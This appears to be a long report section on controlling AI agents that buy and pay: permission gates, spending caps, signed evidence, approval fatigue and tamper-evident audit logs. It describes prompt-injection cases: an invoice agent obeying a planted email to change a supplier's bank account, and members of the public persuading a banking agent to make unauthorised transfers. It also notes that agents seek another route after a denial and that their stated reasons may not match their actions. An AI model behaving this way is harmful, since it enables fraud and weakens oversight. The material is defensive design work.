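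In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser is concerned about the incentives behind the certification. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. The supplier chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on the insurance if they certified bad agents. This does give AIUC a reason to be careful, but how strong a reason depends on how much of the loss it would bear and how soon claims would arrive.

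Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AIUC has since partnered with the AICPA, the established American accountants' body, on a joint offering. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used audit of a service company's general controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partnership should make the certificate more familiar to buyers, but it doesn't by itself remove AIUC's conflict of interest.

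A buyer also has to check what a certificate covers. BlackLine, which makes accounting software, announced in November that its platform had earned AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so suppliers decide what to submit. Zeltser advises customers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest as well as the annual report.

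### Fake raters, new names and changed models

Entry deposits, identity checks and expiring scores each deal with some of the ways in which a good record can mislead:

| Remedy | Fake raters | Bad record dropped for a new name | Changed model under an old name | Cost to honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry deposit | Makes each fake more expensive | The cheat loses the deposit | No effect | Money tied up before the first sale |
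| Identity check | Exposes accounts with one owner | The old record follows the owner | No effect | Paperwork, fees and less privacy |
| Expiring score | Old fake ratings lapse | Can help a cheat who waits | Old evidence lapses | Small sellers struggle to build a record |

1,000 fake ratings cost $2.70 at the median fee on Base. Requiring a $10 deposit from each rater would tie up $10,000 of the attacker's money, but the attacker would get it back unless somebody proved the fraud.

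*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a way to limit the damage from fake raters without identifying them. Each participant sets an amount it is willing to risk on each party it trusts. A payment can go ahead only if a chain of these trust links connects the buyer to the seller with enough unused capacity. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports the result, then releases it after a success or removes it permanently after a bad report. If honest participants have extended €20 in total to a group of fraudsters, the group can't take more than €20, however many fake members vouch for each other. Losses stayed within the limit in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. The design needs some initial participants that everyone assumes are honest, and a new seller pays one of them a fee for its first link.

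Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), modelled a large population whose members meet at random, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can change their names at any time. If everyone trusted newcomers fully, a cheat could escape a bad record by changing names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have earned a good record, and Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better. This treatment also falls on honest newcomers, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

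Entry fees let people trust newcomers sooner, but they exclude anyone who expects to earn little. A deposit would have to be about €2,000 to discourage theft of a single €2,000 order. For a seller who borrows the money at 8% a year, it would cost €160 a year, or the profit on 32 small orders that earn €5 each. A non-refundable fee of €2,000 would take the profit on 400 such orders.

Identity checks cost less when a business already has a signed organisational identifier. A fraudster can still register another company, but that takes longer than creating another account. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension to ERC-8004, would link an agent's identities on different blockchains. Penalties would remain after the agent removed a link, while good ratings would count only while the link was active. The operator could still avoid the penalties by creating an unconnected agent.

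An operator can also change an agent's model without changing its name, as a developer objected in a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*. Identities in that registry are transferable tokens, so an operator can sell one, along with its ratings, to a buyer who did not earn them.

Expiring scores limit how long such evidence counts, but they favour busy sellers. If only the last 90 days count, a seller with 300 clean orders has an estimated reliability of 99.7%, while one with ten orders can reach at most 11/12, or about 92%. A better rule is to discount old ratings after a change of model or owner and keep proven fraud on the record for longer.

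### Giving a score to the gate

A bad rating usually comes after the harm. Ramil and colleagues make a similar point about a system that settles disputes by voting, where one malicious decision can empty a shared fund at once. The gate should therefore use a score to limit how much the company can lose on the next order.

The scoring service should sign each score and include the seller's identifier, the number and size of the transactions behind it, the version of the scoring method, and the dates of issue and expiry. The gate checks the signature and dates, then stores the whole statement with its decision. The finance department decides how large an order each range of scores allows. If *c* is that amount, the limit on a single order is

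*L* = min(€2,000, *c*)

so a poor score can lower the limit, but a perfect one can't raise it above €2,000. If the chair seller's record supports only €500, the gate defers the €1,500 order until a finance manager has looked at it. The monthly limit still applies as well.

The gate applies prohibitions first. If the company has banned a seller for fraud, the gate refuses the order without considering the score. Under *ERC-8107*, a draft Ethereum standard for trust between agents, a party's own refusal to rely on an agent similarly overrides other parties' endorsements.

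The gate also needs a rule for missing scores. If it treated a seller with no score more generously than one with a bad score, a dishonest seller could benefit from knocking the scoring service offline. The gate can therefore allow a small first order if it receives a signed statement that the seller has no history, but it should defer if no statement arrives.

Where a rating costs a fraction of a cent, a rival could also push down an honest seller's score to block its orders, so a person should check the ratings behind any sudden fall. The gate's refusals should not count toward a shared score, because one company's mistyped rule would then hurt the seller's score everywhere.

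## Checking permission at the moment of action

The company can register an agent, issue its credentials and score its suppliers long before there is an order. The gate has to combine this information in the short time between the agent's proposal and the order. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding permission at that point, each time an agent uses a tool. By then the agent may have read new documents, changed its plan and handed work to other agents, so a permission granted at the start is weak evidence that the action it now proposes should be allowed.

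### One order through the gate

It is the following month, and the purchasing agent has spent €6,300. Alice has asked for desks, and the agent proposes to buy four from an approved supplier for €1,900. The gate handles the order in seven steps:

1. It verifies the agent's token, including the signature, the expiry time and the proof that the agent holds the matching secret key.
2. It resolves the delegation chain. The token names Alice and PA-0417, so the gate looks up both. Alice still works for the company, the agent's entry is active, and nobody has withdrawn the grant.
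3. It fetches current facts. The supplier is on the approved list, and the gate's own running total for PA-0417 is €6,300, with no other orders in progress.
4. It standardises the action. The agent wrote the price as "1.900,00 EUR", as a German invoice would, and the gate converts this to the number 1900. A program that took the full stop for a decimal point would see an order for €1.90.
5. It applies the finance department's policy.
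6. It decides. The order would bring the total to €8,200, so the answer is PERMIT, and the gate sets aside €1,900 that no other order can use.
7. It releases a permission for this action alone, which contains a hash of the standardised action, works once and expires after 30 seconds. Before sending the order, the ordering tool calculates the hash again. If the agent has changed four desks to five, the hashes differ and the tool refuses.

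In short pseudocode, the policy and the release look like this:

```
if token is invalid or expired:                      DENY
if the agent, or anyone in its chain, is inactive:   DENY
if amount is not a positive number:                  DENY
if supplier is banned or amount > 2000:              DENY
if a required fact is missing or out of date:        DEFER
if supplier is not on the approved list:             DEFER

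lock the budget for PA-0417:
    if spent + reserved + amount > 10000:            DEFER
    reserved = reserved + amount

PERMIT this action once, within 30 seconds
```

Here `reserved` is money for orders that the gate has permitted but the supplier has not yet confirmed. If an order fails or its permission expires unused, the gate releases the money. The gate checks that the amount is positive because an order for minus €500 would otherwise pass both limits and add €500 to the agent's budget.

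Suppose the connection drops just after the tool sends the order. The agent can't tell whether the supplier received it, so it tries again. The second proposal has the same hash as the first, but it would also have the same hash if Alice wanted four more desks. Fatmi's gate treats an identical action as a repeat unless the policy allows otherwise, and when 64 parallel workers submitted a million copies of one request, none ran twice. To order four more desks, the agent needs to include an order number in the action, keeping the same number for a retry and using a new one for a new order.

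### Capping losses with a running total

With the stolen tokens described earlier, the loss depended on how long the token lasted and how fast the thief worked. A total held by the gate removes both factors. Let *M* be the monthly limit and *s* the amount already spent or reserved. The gate permits an order of *a* euros only if *s* + *a* ≤ *M*, and it adds *a* to *s* before it considers the next order. The total therefore can't pass *M*, and a thief can take at most

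*M* − *s* = €10,000 − €6,300 = €3,700

| Token lifetime | Thief's speed | Loss without a total | Loss with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | One order every 2 minutes | €6,000 | €3,700 |
| 60 minutes | One order every 2 minutes | €60,000 | €3,700 |
| 5 minutes | One order a second | €600,000 | €3,700 |

The cap is weak at the end of the month. A thief who starts just before midnight on the last day could take €3,700 and then another €10,000 a minute later. Capping the total over the previous 30 days would prevent this, but Alice's budget would no longer reset on the first of the month, which may not suit the finance department.

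The lock in the pseudocode makes each reservation a single step, as in the single-use credentials described earlier. Without it, two €1,900 orders arriving together could both pass and bring the total to €10,100. In notes for builders, Fatmi recommends updating the accounts after a PERMIT, based on what the action did. Both orders could still pass under that approach unless the gate also reserves the money when it decides.

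Surapani and colleagues name limits on totals and enforcement while the agent is running as the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents. A limit on the total works well for money because small losses add up predictably. It doesn't help much with an action such as deleting the supplier database, which shouldn't happen even once.

### When every check passes

The desks arrive, and the payment agent has to pay the €1,900. But an agent that processes invoices has read an email that appears to come from the supplier, announcing a new bank account, and has updated the supplier's record. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, gives a very similar example of failure, in which an invoice agent with broad access to financial systems follows planted instructions, alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments.

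The payment agent proposes to pay the account on the record. Its identity is genuine, its token is valid, and the amount is within both limits. A list of approved accounts would have stopped the altered quotation described earlier, but here the fraudster's account is on it. The gate therefore returns PERMIT, and the payment agent becomes a confused deputy.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking identity and permission at every handover and again at the final tool. These checks are good protection against an agent that exceeds its authority, but here they would all rely on the same altered record. It would help more if the company also treated changing a supplier's bank account as a separate action that needs a person's approval. Even then, a busy member of staff might believe the email and approve the change.

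### Signed evidence for one payment

The payment gate therefore needs facts that the email couldn't have altered. The gate proposed by Salfeld-Nebgen, described earlier, accepts only facts that independent sources have signed for one declared action. When the agent declares the payment, the gate returns its identifier with a list of the evidence required. For the desks, the company might ask for these statements:

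| Fact | Who signs it |
|---|---|
| The account belongs to the supplier | A bank that has checked the account holder's name |
| The supplier has confirmed the new account | A member of staff who called the number in the original contract |
| The desks have arrived | The warehouse system |

The agent collects the statements and presents them to the gate, which checks them in five steps:

1. It verifies each signature with a public key that the company registered for that source in advance.
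2. It checks that each statement carries the identifier for this payment.
3. It rejects any statement that has expired.
4. It checks that every required statement is present.
5. It collects the facts from the verified statements and passes only those to the policy. If two sources use the same name for a fact, the gate adds the source's name to each.

The gate then applies the policy and denies the payment unless a rule permits it. In this case, the bank would report that the account belongs to someone else, so the gate would deny the payment.

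Salfeld-Nebgen's own example is an agent that tries to put new software into live use. The agent needs statements from the automated testing system, the code-review system and a security scanner. The policy requires that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that two reviewers approved the code with no comments left unresolved, and that the scanner found no critical or high-severity flaws. If all of this holds, the gate either deploys the software itself or gives the agent a narrow token for doing so. It also issues a signed receipt, which the policy for a later action can require as evidence. The payment policy, for example, could require a receipt showing that the order for the desks went through the gate.

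The sample statement from the test system records that the tests passed and covered 94.2% of the code, but not which version of the software the system tested. A payment design should be stricter and include the account number in the bank's statement, so that the gate can compare it with the account in the payment. Otherwise, the agent could have the bank check the supplier's old account and then pay the new one.

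Besides the risks mentioned earlier, that a source can sign something untrue and that a fact can change before its statement expires, Salfeld-Nebgen lists several other limits:

- The company has to decide which actions need evidence and write the correct rules for them.
- An attacker can steal a source's key.
- An agent can divide a harmful goal into steps that each have proper evidence.
- Where the order of the steps matters for safety, the company needs a fixed procedure as well.
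- Collecting evidence takes time and engineering work.

Requiring this evidence is reasonable for a payment to a new account but not for a box of pens. To reduce the burden, the gate could store the last account number it paid for each supplier and require the bank's statement only when that number changes. Salfeld-Nebgen presents a prototype and worked examples but no measurements, so it is still unclear how much delay the evidence adds.

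### Two gates under test

Fatmi measured decision times for Faramesh, a gate that skips this kind of evidence, using synthetic requests and 256 policies on one Apple M1 workstation. The median was 2.24 milliseconds and the 95th percentile was 9.61. Applying the policy was the slowest part, with a median of 0.94 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 for recording the decision and 0.42 for standardising the action.

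In a test of 10,000 requests with the same meaning, Faramesh produced the same hash every time. But it treats equivalent requests alike only where its schemas cover the differences between them. In one of Fatmi's examples, "billing" and "svc_billing" count as the same service because a list of equivalent names includes both. If the company's list has "Nordic Desks Ltd" but not "NordicDesks Online", the gate may treat one supplier as two, and a per-supplier spending limit would apply to each name separately. The safe choice is to hold orders with unknown names until someone checks them, though this adds some work whenever a supplier changes its name.

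Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a gate that faced human attackers. Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists the kinds of action it may take and its limits. The agent's software has to stop before each tool call and wait for the gate, which asks:

- Is the passport active?
- Does it cover this kind of action?
- Is there a policy for the action?
- Has the agent passed strict enough identity checks for that policy?
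- Does any rule forbid the details, such as the amount or the recipient?

The software denies the action if any answer is wrong. The design also includes a third outcome, referring the action to a person, but the software didn't yet support it.

In the test, members of the public tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. The policy was permissive at the easiest level and strict at the hardest, which had a $5,000 prize. By March 2026 the gate had made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions.

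| | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

At the easiest level, the model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts. The gate denied only five of the 586 requests that reached it, so nearly everyone who persuaded the model got the money.

This is good evidence that a persuaded model can't get past a fixed rule, but much weaker evidence that the gate can tell good payments from bad ones. Uchibeke says in one place that the strict policy has no capabilities and a $0 limit, which would block every transfer, and in another that it allows transfers to listed recipients. Uchibeke gives no figures for how many legitimate payments each policy allowed. Participants also chose which level to attempt, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the gate.

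The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's cloud service, not counting network time. Fetching the passport took about 20 of those milliseconds and applying the policy about 15. A local version took 174 milliseconds because it had to launch a separate Python process. Both times are acceptable for a purchase, since the tools agents use often take 200 milliseconds to several seconds.

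The sample passport includes a daily cap, but the tested version checks each call separately, so a series of small transfers could together exceed the cap. Uchibeke's draft of the next version adds running totals.

### A revoked identity in the cache

To avoid a lookup for every order, a gate can keep a temporary copy, called a cache, of what it finds in the register. Suppose it keeps each copy for 60 seconds. It looks up PA-0417 at 10:00:00, and Bruno suspends the agent one second later. The gate can still permit an order at 10:00:59, and that permission lasts another 30 seconds, so the last order could go out almost 90 seconds after the suspension.

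A company with 500 agents that each propose one action a second needs 500 lookups a second without a cache, and about eight with a 60-second cache. A sensible choice is to use the cache for low-risk actions, such as reading an invoice, and to look up the agent afresh for every payment. This makes payments slower, and they stop when the register is offline. The register can also alert the gate when someone suspends an agent, but alerts can get lost, so cached answers still need to expire.

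Fatmi's design can also cache whole decisions, as long as the action, the policy and the relevant state stay the same. Whoever builds the gate has to include the agent's status in that state, or the gate can keep reusing an old PERMIT for an agent that Bruno has suspended.

### Facts that change after the check

The gate may check the supplier's bank account and permit the payment ten seconds before the payment service reads the account number from the supplier's record. If someone edits the record in between, the money goes to an account the gate never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The fix for an account number is simple. The gate puts the number in the permission, and the payment service has to use that number.

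Other facts can't be fixed like this. Alice might resign during those ten seconds, or a court might freeze the supplier's account. A shorter expiry time reduces the risk, but the agent has to collect evidence more often. For facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests checking again immediately before the action. Fatmi points out that removing the problem completely would require locking all the shared data, which would delay everyone else's work.

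The gap can be longer with AI agents because the model may spend time reasoning between checking a fact and using it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes using an AI model to examine every ordered pair of tools and label the pairs where a change between the two calls could cause harm. A monitor then stops the agent and alerts the user if a risky sequence occurs. Another remedy is to combine the two tools so that the agent can, for example, check an account and pay in a single call.

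According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these measures and some rewritten prompts reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% across 66 tasks. That helps, but 8% is far too high for payments. Later research found the same problem in ten open-source agents that operate web browsers, where a page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks.

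### When the identity service is down

If the identity service doesn't respond, the gate can't check whether PA-0417 is still active. Fatmi and Uchibeke both make refusal the default when a gate can't complete its checks. In Fatmi's tests, all 200 simulated timeouts and emergency stops led to DENY or DEFER. Refusing by default is safe, but one broken service can then stop every agent in the company, including those doing urgent work. Uchibeke lets operators switch the default to permitting actions during development or a migration. The gate logs the change, but someone could forget to switch it back.

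A company can also choose something in between. For example, the gate could rely on an agent's last known status for up to an hour and let each agent spend €300 in total with approved suppliers during that time. With 40 agents, the most the company could lose is €12,000, which it can compare with the cost of an hour's lost work. The limit has to apply to an agent's total spending, because if it applied only to each order, an attacker with a stolen token could disrupt the identity service and place small orders for as long as the outage lasted.

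For larger orders, DEFER is better than DENY because the gate can evaluate them again once the service is available again. Deferred orders should still expire after a day or so, since Alice may have bought the desks elsewhere by then.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Many of the safeguards above rely on a person to make the final decision. Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 orders a day and the gate refers 10% of them to a finance manager. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take five hours a day, so the manager would probably spend a few seconds on each instead.

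Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. Repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. This is a good reason not to use past approvals to determine which orders a gate permits automatically.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working with files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent acted without prompting the user, which some users preferred to answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

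Showing fewer prompts doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a user study in which people wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. The rules blocked fewer of these actions than ordinary approval prompts did.

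*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. "Pay €1,900 to the desk supplier?" looks harmless, so the manager needs to know that the account changed yesterday because of an email and that the bank couldn't match the name. The approval should also apply only to the exact action on the screen, because agents can carry out something different from what the user approved.

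There are several ways to ask less often, each with a price:

- A person can approve a whole plan in advance, which NIST calls a "flight plan". But the manager would approve the plan for buying desks before anyone had seen the fraudulent email.
- The agent can work without prompts inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. Anthropic reports that this reduced prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). It is much less useful for payments, because the money has to leave the sandbox.
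- A second AI model can review the actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that this is often the only alternative that commercial agents offer, and that users may have little or no control over the reviewer.

For purchasing, fixed rules should probably handle routine orders, leaving the manager to decide on new suppliers, changed bank accounts and orders that would exceed the monthly total. If this reduces referrals from 10% of orders to 2%, the manager has an hour a day to make 20 decisions. But another 80 orders a day, each worth up to €2,000, then go out without anyone looking at them.

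*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when someone denies a request. If the manager rejects the desks because the office is closing, the agent may propose cheaper desks from another supplier. The manager should be able to refuse the whole task as well as the single order, and the gate should then block any further orders for that task.

An approval can also protect the company only if the action waits for it. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) separates approvals that can pause an action before it takes effect from those where the evidence arrives afterwards or the agent's own platform went ahead without a firm stop. A log might record all of them as "reviewed by finance", but a review that starts after the bank has sent the €1,900 can only help to recover the money.

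## Keeping records that trace an action to the people behind it

A month after the chairs arrive, an auditor finds a dozen identical ones in the storeroom, all older than the order, and asks why the company bought more. The auditor has to establish which instance placed the order, on whose authority it did so, what facts the order was based on, which version of the policy applied, and what effect the order had. The gate's log covers only part of this, so the full record has to draw on several systems.

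### The record of one order

| Field | The chair order | System that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | T-58213 | The system that received Alice's request |
| Request | Alice, Tuesday, 9:12: "twelve office chairs" | The chat system |
| Instance | PA-0417, instance 3 | The identity system |
| Model and configuration | The versions in use on Tuesday | The register |
| Grant | G-112, from Alice, with both spending limits | The authorisation server |
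| Accountable owner | Bruno, as of Tuesday | The register |
| Facts | €7,900 already spent; supplier approved | The ledger and the supplier list |
| Policy | Version 31 | The gate |
| Decision | PERMIT at 9:14:07, no approval needed | The gate |
| Order sent | Twelve chairs, €1,740 | The ordering tool |
| Effect | Supplier's order number; delivery note | The supplier and the warehouse |

Several of these values can change after the order. If Bruno changes jobs before the audit, the register will list his successor instead. The record therefore needs a copy of Tuesday's values, although a register entry should link to current limits rather than copy them.

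The decision and the effect need separate fields because PERMIT shows only that the order was allowed. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want tools and outside services to record each request as they receive it, not as the agent reports it. If the agent reports ordering twelve chairs but the supplier's system received an order for twenty, the two records will disagree.

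Orders that were never sent also need to be recorded. Wang proposes a "non-execution proof" for actions that the gate blocked or the agent abandoned. A run of refused orders to a banned supplier, for example, may be the first sign that someone has taken control of an agent.

Wang would also record what the agent assumed when it acted. For the chairs, this might be "no chairs in stock". The auditor could then check whether the stock system was wrong on Tuesday or the agent never consulted it. But a model's written reasons don't always match what led to its choice, so the auditor should compare the stated assumption with the stock system's log.

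### One identifier across every log

Without a shared identifier, the auditor might have to work from three lines like these:

```
Authorisation server   09:14:05   token issued to PA-0417
Gate                   09:14:07   PERMIT purchase, 1740 EUR
Ordering tool          09:14:06   order sent, 1740 EUR
```

The ordering tool's clock is slow, so the order seems to have gone out before the gate permitted it. If another instance bought the same chairs in the same minute, the auditor couldn't tell which permission belonged to which order. Writing T-58213 on all three lines links them but doesn't show which event came first.

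To show the sequence, Kühlewind and Birkholz add a second identifier to each record, which points to the event that led to it. An auditor can then put the events in order even if a clock is wrong, and use the two identifiers together to rebuild the whole task. They propose four types of record, and for the chairs the sequence might look like this:

| Event | Led to by | Type of record | Content |
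|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Interaction | Alice asks for twelve chairs |
| 2 | 1 | Action | The purchasing agent orders them for €1,740 |
| 3 | 2 | Delegation | It passes on authority to pay this supplier €1,740 |
| 4 | 3 | Action | The payment agent pays |
| 5 | 4 | Authorisation transition | The authority to pay expires |

Records of the last type cover every change in what an agent may do, including new grants, approvals and revocations. An auditor who reads them in order can work out what the payment agent was allowed to do at any moment, even if its permissions have changed since.

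The agent shouldn't choose the transaction identifier, because a compromised agent could attach its order to somebody else's task. In a sample from Kühlewind and Birkholz, the identifier is inside the access token, which the authorisation server signs. The server then has to copy the identifier into a new token whenever one agent hands work to another. Even then, the identifier can't show which sub-agent acted if several share a credential.

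How widely the identifier can be used depends on who controls the systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent, so it can require a common identifier. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules, which have to include the identifier. In the third, the open environments mentioned earlier, a company may have to rely on its own records of what it sent and received.

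Kühlewind and Birkholz illustrate the difficulty with a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Each company may have a complete log of its own part, but unless the logs are linked, the traveller can't show which agent departed from the request, or whom to ask for a refund.

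### Naming the people

Wang's software builds a certificate for each action, which includes an accountability chain with five entries. For the chair order they would be:

| Entry | The chair order |
|---|---|
| Requested by | Alice |
| Policy owner | The finance department |
| Runtime owner | The purchasing systems team |
| Final authority | The system that issues the certificate |
| Approvers | None |

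This is more useful than a single name because the auditor can go to the team responsible for the problem. That would be the finance department if policy version 31 contained a mistyped limit, or the purchasing systems team if the agent ran with the wrong tools.

The fourth entry is less satisfactory. Wang expects the certificate system to have final authority, so that an outside platform can't overrule its record of an action, but software can't be held accountable for buying unwanted chairs. The company should add Bruno as the accountable owner and name a person for each department in the chain, since departments merge and change their names.

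The certificate also supports a replay, in which Wang's software recomputes the record and flags missing evidence, altered content, a changed policy or a materially different risk result. Suppose the finance department has since lowered the limit to €1,500. A simple replay under the new policy would suggest that the gate should have refused the chairs, but Wang's would report that the policy had changed.

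A successful replay doesn't mean that the evidence is complete. Wang expects up to four receipts for an action, from before the agent receives its input, before and after it uses a tool, and before it produces its output. Completeness is

*ρ* = expected receipts that arrived / receipts expected

so an ordering tool that reports only before and after each call scores 2/4, or 0.5. Wang tested the software on 96 cases, built by running 24 templates on four types of platform. Every case was ready for replay, but average completeness was only 0.516, partly because some platforms report an action only after it has happened.

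The same test also shows why a company should test its records separately from its gate. When Wang removed the part that protects records against changes, the software still made the right decision in every case. But the records no longer had stable fingerprints, and the share of actions that ended with a complete proof fell from 100% to 70.8%. Wang keeps the test cases private, so outsiders can't check how typical they are.

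### Detecting changes with a hash chain

An administrator who made a mistake may want to edit the log before the auditor arrives. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Let *r*ᵢ be the *i*th entry in the log and *H* a hash function. With each entry, the log stores the fingerprint

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

so each fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it. Suppose the chair order is entry 2:

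1. The log computes *h*₂ from *h*₁ and the text of the order, including the price of €1,740.
2. It computes *h*₃ from *h*₂ and the next entry, and continues in the same way.
3. Someone later changes the price to €1,470.
4. The auditor recomputes *h*₂ from the altered text and gets a different fingerprint from the one in the log.
5. If the culprit has replaced *h*₂ as well, the mismatch appears at *h*₃.

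To hide the edit, the culprit has to replace every later fingerprint. Anyone with full control of the log can do this in seconds, so a copy of the latest fingerprint has to be kept outside their control. If the company sends one to an outside party every hour, the log will no longer match that copy if someone edits an older entry. Entries added since the last copy was sent can still be changed without detection. The copy also reveals whether someone has cut earlier entries off the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

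Salfeld-Nebgen includes the signed result of each decision in a log of this kind. An outsider can then repeat the gate's checks on the evidence, apply the policy again and follow the fingerprints through the log. This only works if the company has kept the old policies and the old public keys, and it may have replaced the keys several times by then.

Salfeld-Nebgen also allows for a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. To prove that the chair order is in a log of a million entries, the company needs to show only that entry and about 20 fingerprints. A plain chain would require data on every later entry up to the anchor. The shorter proof is useful in a dispute with one supplier, who should not see the company's other orders.

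### Signed receipts

A transparency log is an append-only log, usually run by someone else, that issues receipts for what it stores. For the chairs, the process would be:

1. The company's recording service signs the record of the order.
2. It sends the signed record, or just its hash, to the transparency log.
3. The log adds it at the next position and returns a signed receipt with that position.
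4. The company stores the receipt with the record.
5. The auditor checks both signatures and confirms that the record still matches the receipt.

Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish this from attestation, which is evidence of which software produced the record and how that software was configured at the time, though a record can have both. They also want the recording service to be independent of the agent, because an agent's own log can't settle a dispute with an outsider.

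Receipts support non-repudiation, which means having strong enough evidence that a party can't credibly deny what it sent or received. If the supplier signs a receipt for twelve chairs at €1,740, it can't later say that the order was for ten. The supplier can't use the DPoP proof described earlier to show that the company's agent agreed to €1,740, because the proof leaves out the contents of a request. For that, the agent has to sign the order's contents with a key that no other program holds.

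The company could still claim that someone stole the key. A receipt dated before the company reported the theft weakens that claim, though the thief may have had the key for weeks before anyone noticed. The signature also proves only that someone used the key, not that Alice wanted the chairs.

These measures don't ensure that the information in a record is true. In the earlier fraud, an email led an agent to put a criminal's bank account on the supplier's record. A log would correctly show that the payment gate found the account on that record and permitted the payment, and every fingerprint and signature would be valid, even though the account wasn't the supplier's.

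A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude. The best check is to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps for their own reasons. If the bank statement shows 412 agent payments and the gate's log shows 409 permitted ones, at least three payments either bypassed the gate or went unrecorded. This works well for payments, but there may be no second record when an agent only reads a confidential file.

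### Article 12 of the AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations, monitor the system after its sale and oversee it in use. Other articles require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

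The duty applies only to high-risk systems. With some exceptions, a system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Alice's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants for the purchasing department probably would be.

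The obligations don't apply until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish detailed guidance. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which changed the dates, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

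Article 12 requires less than the record at the start of this section. It lists specific details to log, including who verified the results, only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. It doesn't require other systems to link each action to a grant and an accountable owner, or to protect logs with hash chains. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to identify who was behind an order.

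### The IETF session on traceability

Companies can't easily join their records until they agree on a format. In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on this problem in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Kühlewind argued that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each record part of what happens, but have no common way to connect a user's intent with the chain of delegation and the resulting action.

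The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, but a "birds of a feather" session went ahead at its November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to discuss whether a problem is clear enough, and has enough support, to justify a working group. The agenda ruled out presentations of particular solutions. It allotted 15 minutes to examples from consumers, companies setting up cloud services, and audio and text conversations, then half an hour to open discussion of the proposed group's scope.

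The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz was still an individual proposal in September, and the field names in its samples are placeholders. A company that wants linked records now should use its own identifiers and keep them in a separate field, so that it can adopt a standard format later without rewriting old entries.

### Privacy, trade secrets and company borders

A full record can expose sensitive information. Alice may have told the agent that one chair is for a colleague with a back injury, which puts health information in the chat log. The agent's reasoning may include the prices other suppliers quoted, which are trade secrets. The auditor needs some of this material, but a thief or a curious administrator could read it too.

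One remedy is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The company might delete the conversation after six months but keep the grant, the decision and the order for as long as it keeps invoices. Deleting the conversation protects the privacy of Alice's colleague, but if a dispute starts in the seventh month, nobody can check whether Alice asked for twelve chairs or two. A short summary that Alice confirms when she orders would preserve the quantity without the medical details.

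Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that a transparency log be able to hold only a hash of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere under tighter control. A hash can still reveal simple facts. An outsider who knew everything in a record except its price could hash the record with each of the 2,000 whole-euro prices up to the agent's limit and see which hash matched. Adding a long random value to the record before hashing prevents this. When the company later deletes the text and the random value, the hash remains and the chain is still valid.

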